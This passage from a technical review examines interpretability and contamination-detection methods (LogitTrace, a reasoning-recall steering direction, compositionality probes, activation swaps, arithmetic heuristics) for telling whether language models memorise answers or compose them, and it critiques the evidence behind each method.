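These figures don't establish the claim that local memorisation is the main driver of errors. For each token, one of the three contexts must have the highest score, even if all the scores are low. Without the same figures for correct tokens, it is unclear whether local context is particularly associated with mistakes. A model that calculates its answer can also score highly, because numbers are much more common than words after an equals sign and any competent model will expect a number there.

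The scores help locate errors. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong about 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for a token chosen at random. However, the wrong token in a calculation is usually a number, so a comparison with randomly chosen numbers would be fairer.

Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual versions. This would make sense if familiar patterns help only when they fit the problem and otherwise mislead. But the unusual versions, which used larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, were also harder, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.0% to 25.6%.

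Both counting methods need a searchable copy of the training data. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, that fully met this requirement, and Pythia was too weak for their tasks. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can run these tests on them. Even with full access, a phrase count can miss paraphrases and translations.

### Reading and changing internal activity

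A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer updates. Researchers study these numbers in three main ways:

- A probe is a classifier that reads some property from the activations.
- An activation direction is a line through the space of possible activations. Measuring how far an input lies along it reduces thousands of numbers to one.
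- A causal intervention changes some of the activations while the model is running, to see whether the output changes.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as the neural chunking experiments that steered a model towards or away from "cheesecake".

### How early an answer forms

A model that recalls an answer might settle on it in an earlier layer than a model that works it out. *LogitTrace* uses this idea to detect contamination in mathematics problems. After each layer, it applies the model's final output step as if no layers remained, which gives a provisional probability for each digit from 0 to 9. A small neural network then classifies the problem as contaminated or clean from how these probabilities change across the layers.

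The contaminated examples were older competition and benchmark problems whose text the model could complete word for word. The clean examples came from three other collections, which the paper says appeared after the models. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Version of the problem | Contaminated problems flagged | Clean problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 5.6% |
| Rephrased | 63.1% | 2.2% |
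| Small changes in wording | 60.1% | 1.5% |
| Translated into French | 20.0% | 1.5% |

Checking whether the model could complete the text caught only 16.7% of the rephrased contaminated problems, so the internal signal is more robust to rewording. But the two groups came from different benchmarks, so the detector may partly have learned to distinguish their subjects, difficulty or typical answers.

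In an experiment with known exposure, researchers kept the detector fixed and trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of target problems. The detector flagged 2.2% of these problems before training and between 14.9% and 45.1% afterwards, with the share rising as training could adjust more weights. The problems were the same throughout, so differences between benchmarks cannot explain the increase. However, training on similar problems might also have raised the rate. The detector still missed more than half of the target problems, even with the most adjustable weights, when the model could complete 78.5% of the problem texts exactly.

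The detector also classified 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU as familiar to Qwen-2.5-Math-7B. The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those questions than on the rest. Contamination could explain the difference, but a model may also settle early on an answer to an easy question it has never seen.

The keyword-only case in the same paper is much weaker evidence of recall than it appears, because the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry" still specify the whole problem. A model can divide 360 by 5 to get 72 without remembering the original question. The tested model also answered 60 for a hexagon, which is correct, and 80 for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides. These answers suggest that the model memorised a formula and applies it to new numbers, sometimes where it makes no sense, rather than recalling a stored answer.

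### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed that how much a model reasons rather than recalls depends largely on one direction in its activations. To find it, they averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that need recall. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for reasoning and (1, 4) for recall, the direction would be (4, −2).

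The researchers could then push the model along this direction:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

With *α* = 0.5, a question at (2, 4) would move to (4, 3), closer to the reasoning average. A negative *α* would move it towards recall.

They divided the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into reasoning and recall questions by asking GPT-4o how much reasoning each needed. In LLaMA3-8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers pushed the models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and recall on recall questions.

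| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, recall | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

The direction affects performance, but the labels describe types of question, not how the model answers them. A model that recalls the answer to a famous algebra problem is still answering a "reasoning" question. The gains could also have other causes, such as the model's output matching the answer format better.

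Hong and colleagues also tested 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered incorrectly and that lay on the "wrong" side of the boundary. Moving them to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But the model started with none right, so any disturbance that changed its answers would probably have corrected some.

Hong and colleagues' most relevant evidence comes from comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Pushing models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a very small push slightly improved accuracy on the originals. They suggest that the models had partly memorised GSM8K. This is plausible, but if the altered problems are slightly harder, accuracy on them may fall more under any disturbance.

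Nabi (2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same after further training in *Beyond Fixed Directions*. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones of similar length. In the original model, a single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy.

After the further training, a new direction separated the questions almost as well, at 99.5%. Its average cosine similarity to the old direction was 0.453, where 1 would mean no change. The two were still related, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.03. This doesn't show whether the old direction could still sort the questions, so anyone using one to monitor a model would need to recheck it after each round of training.

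Nabi also found that a classifier using only the words in the questions was 96% accurate. In an earlier comparison without matched lengths, question length alone gave about 96.5% accuracy. A direction can therefore separate reasoning questions from factual ones without measuring how the model answers them. Nabi did not intervene on the activations, so his results don't show whether the direction controls anything.

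### Adjectives that change a noun

Information can be present inside a model that still answers wrongly, as with the leg counts that a probe could read from a picture. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, looked for a similar gap in three language tasks:

- AddOne tests whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that she set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
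- PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb tests whether a compound names a type of the noun inside it. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

Dhar and colleagues tested 12 models from four families. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were not consistently better. On AddOne, for example, one version of LLaMA-2 scored 78.0%, while its instruction-trained counterpart scored 18.0%. Yet probes trained on the models' activations for AddOne and PLANE predicted the right answers better than chance. The researchers conclude that the models reliably develop compositional representations but often fail to use them.

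Some of the poor scores may come from models giving the same answer to every question. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33% on PLANE, which uses a weighted F1 score. The F1 for "yes" combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and the weighted score averages this with the F1 for "no". On a balanced yes-or-no test, a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% for "yes" and 0% for "no", which averages 33.3%. If these five models did this, we can learn little about composition from their scores.

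The probe results are also weaker than the conclusion suggests. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn that "alleged" usually blocks the implication even if the model has not combined "alleged" with "thief". Testing the probe on new pairings of familiar adjectives and nouns would help. The similarity analysis of vision models gave more direct evidence about the code, because it compared every combination with every other. Dhar and colleagues say that their results do not establish a causal link between the representations and the answers.

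### Swapping the middle of a two-step question

Interventions can test whether a model uses an intermediate step. When asked "What is the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands?", a model could recall "yen" directly from "Mount Fuji" and "currency", or it could first identify the country as Japan and then recall Japan's currency.

One way to test this is to damage the activations that seem to represent Japan. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measures the effect of such damage as the fall in the probability of the correct answer:

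effect = probability in the normal run − probability after the change

If the probability of "yen" fell from 0.80 to 0.15, the effect would be 0.65. But damage to an unrelated part of the calculation might also make "yen" less likely. Swapping Japan for another country is more informative because the researcher can predict the new answer. If the researcher inserts the activations for Mexico, the model should output "peso".

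*CaKE* (2025) reports swaps of this kind in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Replacing the intermediate entity produced the predicted answer in 85.35% of cases. Replacing the relation, which would be like changing "currency" to "capital", did so in 56.20%. A system that stored only whole questions with their answers would have no separate entry for the country, so these swaps should not produce the predicted answers. The lower figure for relations may mean that the model stores them less separately, or that the researchers replaced only part of what represents them.

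Good controls strengthen this evidence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses invented words, so that a model cannot have learned the facts in training. It also inserts the same activations at an unrelated place in the text to check that the location matters.

Another control replaces an intermediate result with the same result from a different question. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests this in a transformer that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. When the researchers swapped only the part of the activations that identified the entity, the model kept its original answer to ten-step questions in at least 99.57% of cases. The model therefore used the entity in the same way however it had reached it, as a reusable part requires. The small transformers trained on tasks with a repeated symbol had failed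 to do this.

The method also works with pictures. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes 40 questions that required a vision-language model to identify a country from its flag, find the capital and then give a fact about that city. Changing the model's internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and changing its representation of the capital as well did so more reliably.

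Recall still plays a part when a swap succeeds, because the link between Japan and the yen is a stored fact. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes the process as looking up intermediate entities one by one in successive layers. The model recalls a fact at each step and composes these facts by using the result of one step in the next.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

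*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules, rather than one general procedure. It classifies individual neurons in the network by the results they promote. For example, one neuron promotes results between 4 and 6, and the output tokens it promotes most include 5, 05 and 005.

Three rules of this general kind would be enough to solve 26 + 37:

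- A number in the twenties plus one in the thirties gives a result from 50 to 68.
- Last digits of 6 and 7 give a result that ends in 3, leaving 53 and 63.
- If both last digits are at least 5, the result is at least 60, leaving only 63.

A model could have memorised each of these rules separately. None of them calculates the sum, but together they give the right answer even if 26 + 37 was not in the training data.

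Researchers can test such an account by switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a given sum. If the account is right, this should reduce accuracy on that sum more than switching off the same number of other neurons. It should also do little harm to sums that don't depend on those rules. A general loss of accuracy would be much less informative, because the neurons might just be needed for reading numbers.

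Whether the model recalls or composes the answer 63 depends on what counts as a part. It recalls the rules but composes the answer from them. This differs from column addition, which applies the same few operations to every digit. The model's method may fail when no combination of rules narrows the result to one number.

### When both routes contribute

A direct association and a two-step lookup can also support the same answer at once. Suppose a model gives "yen" a probability of 0.90. A researcher can switch off the two-step route, the direct association or both:

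| What the researcher switches off | Probability of "yen" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Two-step route | 0.60 |
| Direct association | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.05 |

Switching off the two-step route lowers the probability of "yen" by 0.30 if the direct association is still active, and by 0.65 if the direct association has already been switched off. The share of the answer attributed to composition therefore depends on the order in which the routes are switched off. Either route alone is enough to make "yen" the likely answer, so neither is necessary.

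A researcher could average the two figures, but this would only divide the credit by convention, without showing which route the model used. Asking what would happen if one route were unavailable is more useful. For example, if the question were about a new mountain in an invented country, the model would have no direct association to rely on.

### Access, validation and failure

The methods differ in what they need and in how well researchers have tested them on cases where the right verdict is known.

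| Method | Access needed | Validation against known cases | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of related phrases | Training data and output probabilities | Estimated influence of individual documents, but no set of answers known to be recalled | Common material is also easier to learn from; counts miss paraphrases |
| Token scores (STIM) | Training data and output probabilities | Tokens marked as wrong, which is not the same as recalled | Correct calculation can follow common patterns; some context always has the highest score |
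| Answer formation across layers | Activations and output layer | The same problems before and after training on them; at most 45.1% flagged | Easy problems may look familiar; different benchmarks may have different answers |
| Reasoning direction | Activations, and the ability to change them | Labels for types of question, plus changes in accuracy | The direction may reflect topic or wording, and can move with further training |
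| Probe for adjectives and nouns | Activations | Correct answers to the questions, but no cases of known composition | The probe may learn the task itself; the model may not use the information |
| Swapped intermediate result | Activations, and the ability to change them | A specific new answer that follows from the swap | Another route may supply the original answer; the swap may disturb something else |
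| Neurons switched off | Activations, and the ability to change them | A predicted loss on particular sums | Damage may be general; other neurons may compensate |

Developers could compare these methods by training a model on a randomly chosen half of a set of new problems, then testing how well each method identifies that half. Random selection would prevent systematic differences in topic or difficulty between the halves. Identifying the training problems still wouldn't show whether the model recalled a particular answer, because it could have solved the problem by working through its parts. Changing the model's internal activity while it answers those problems could test this.
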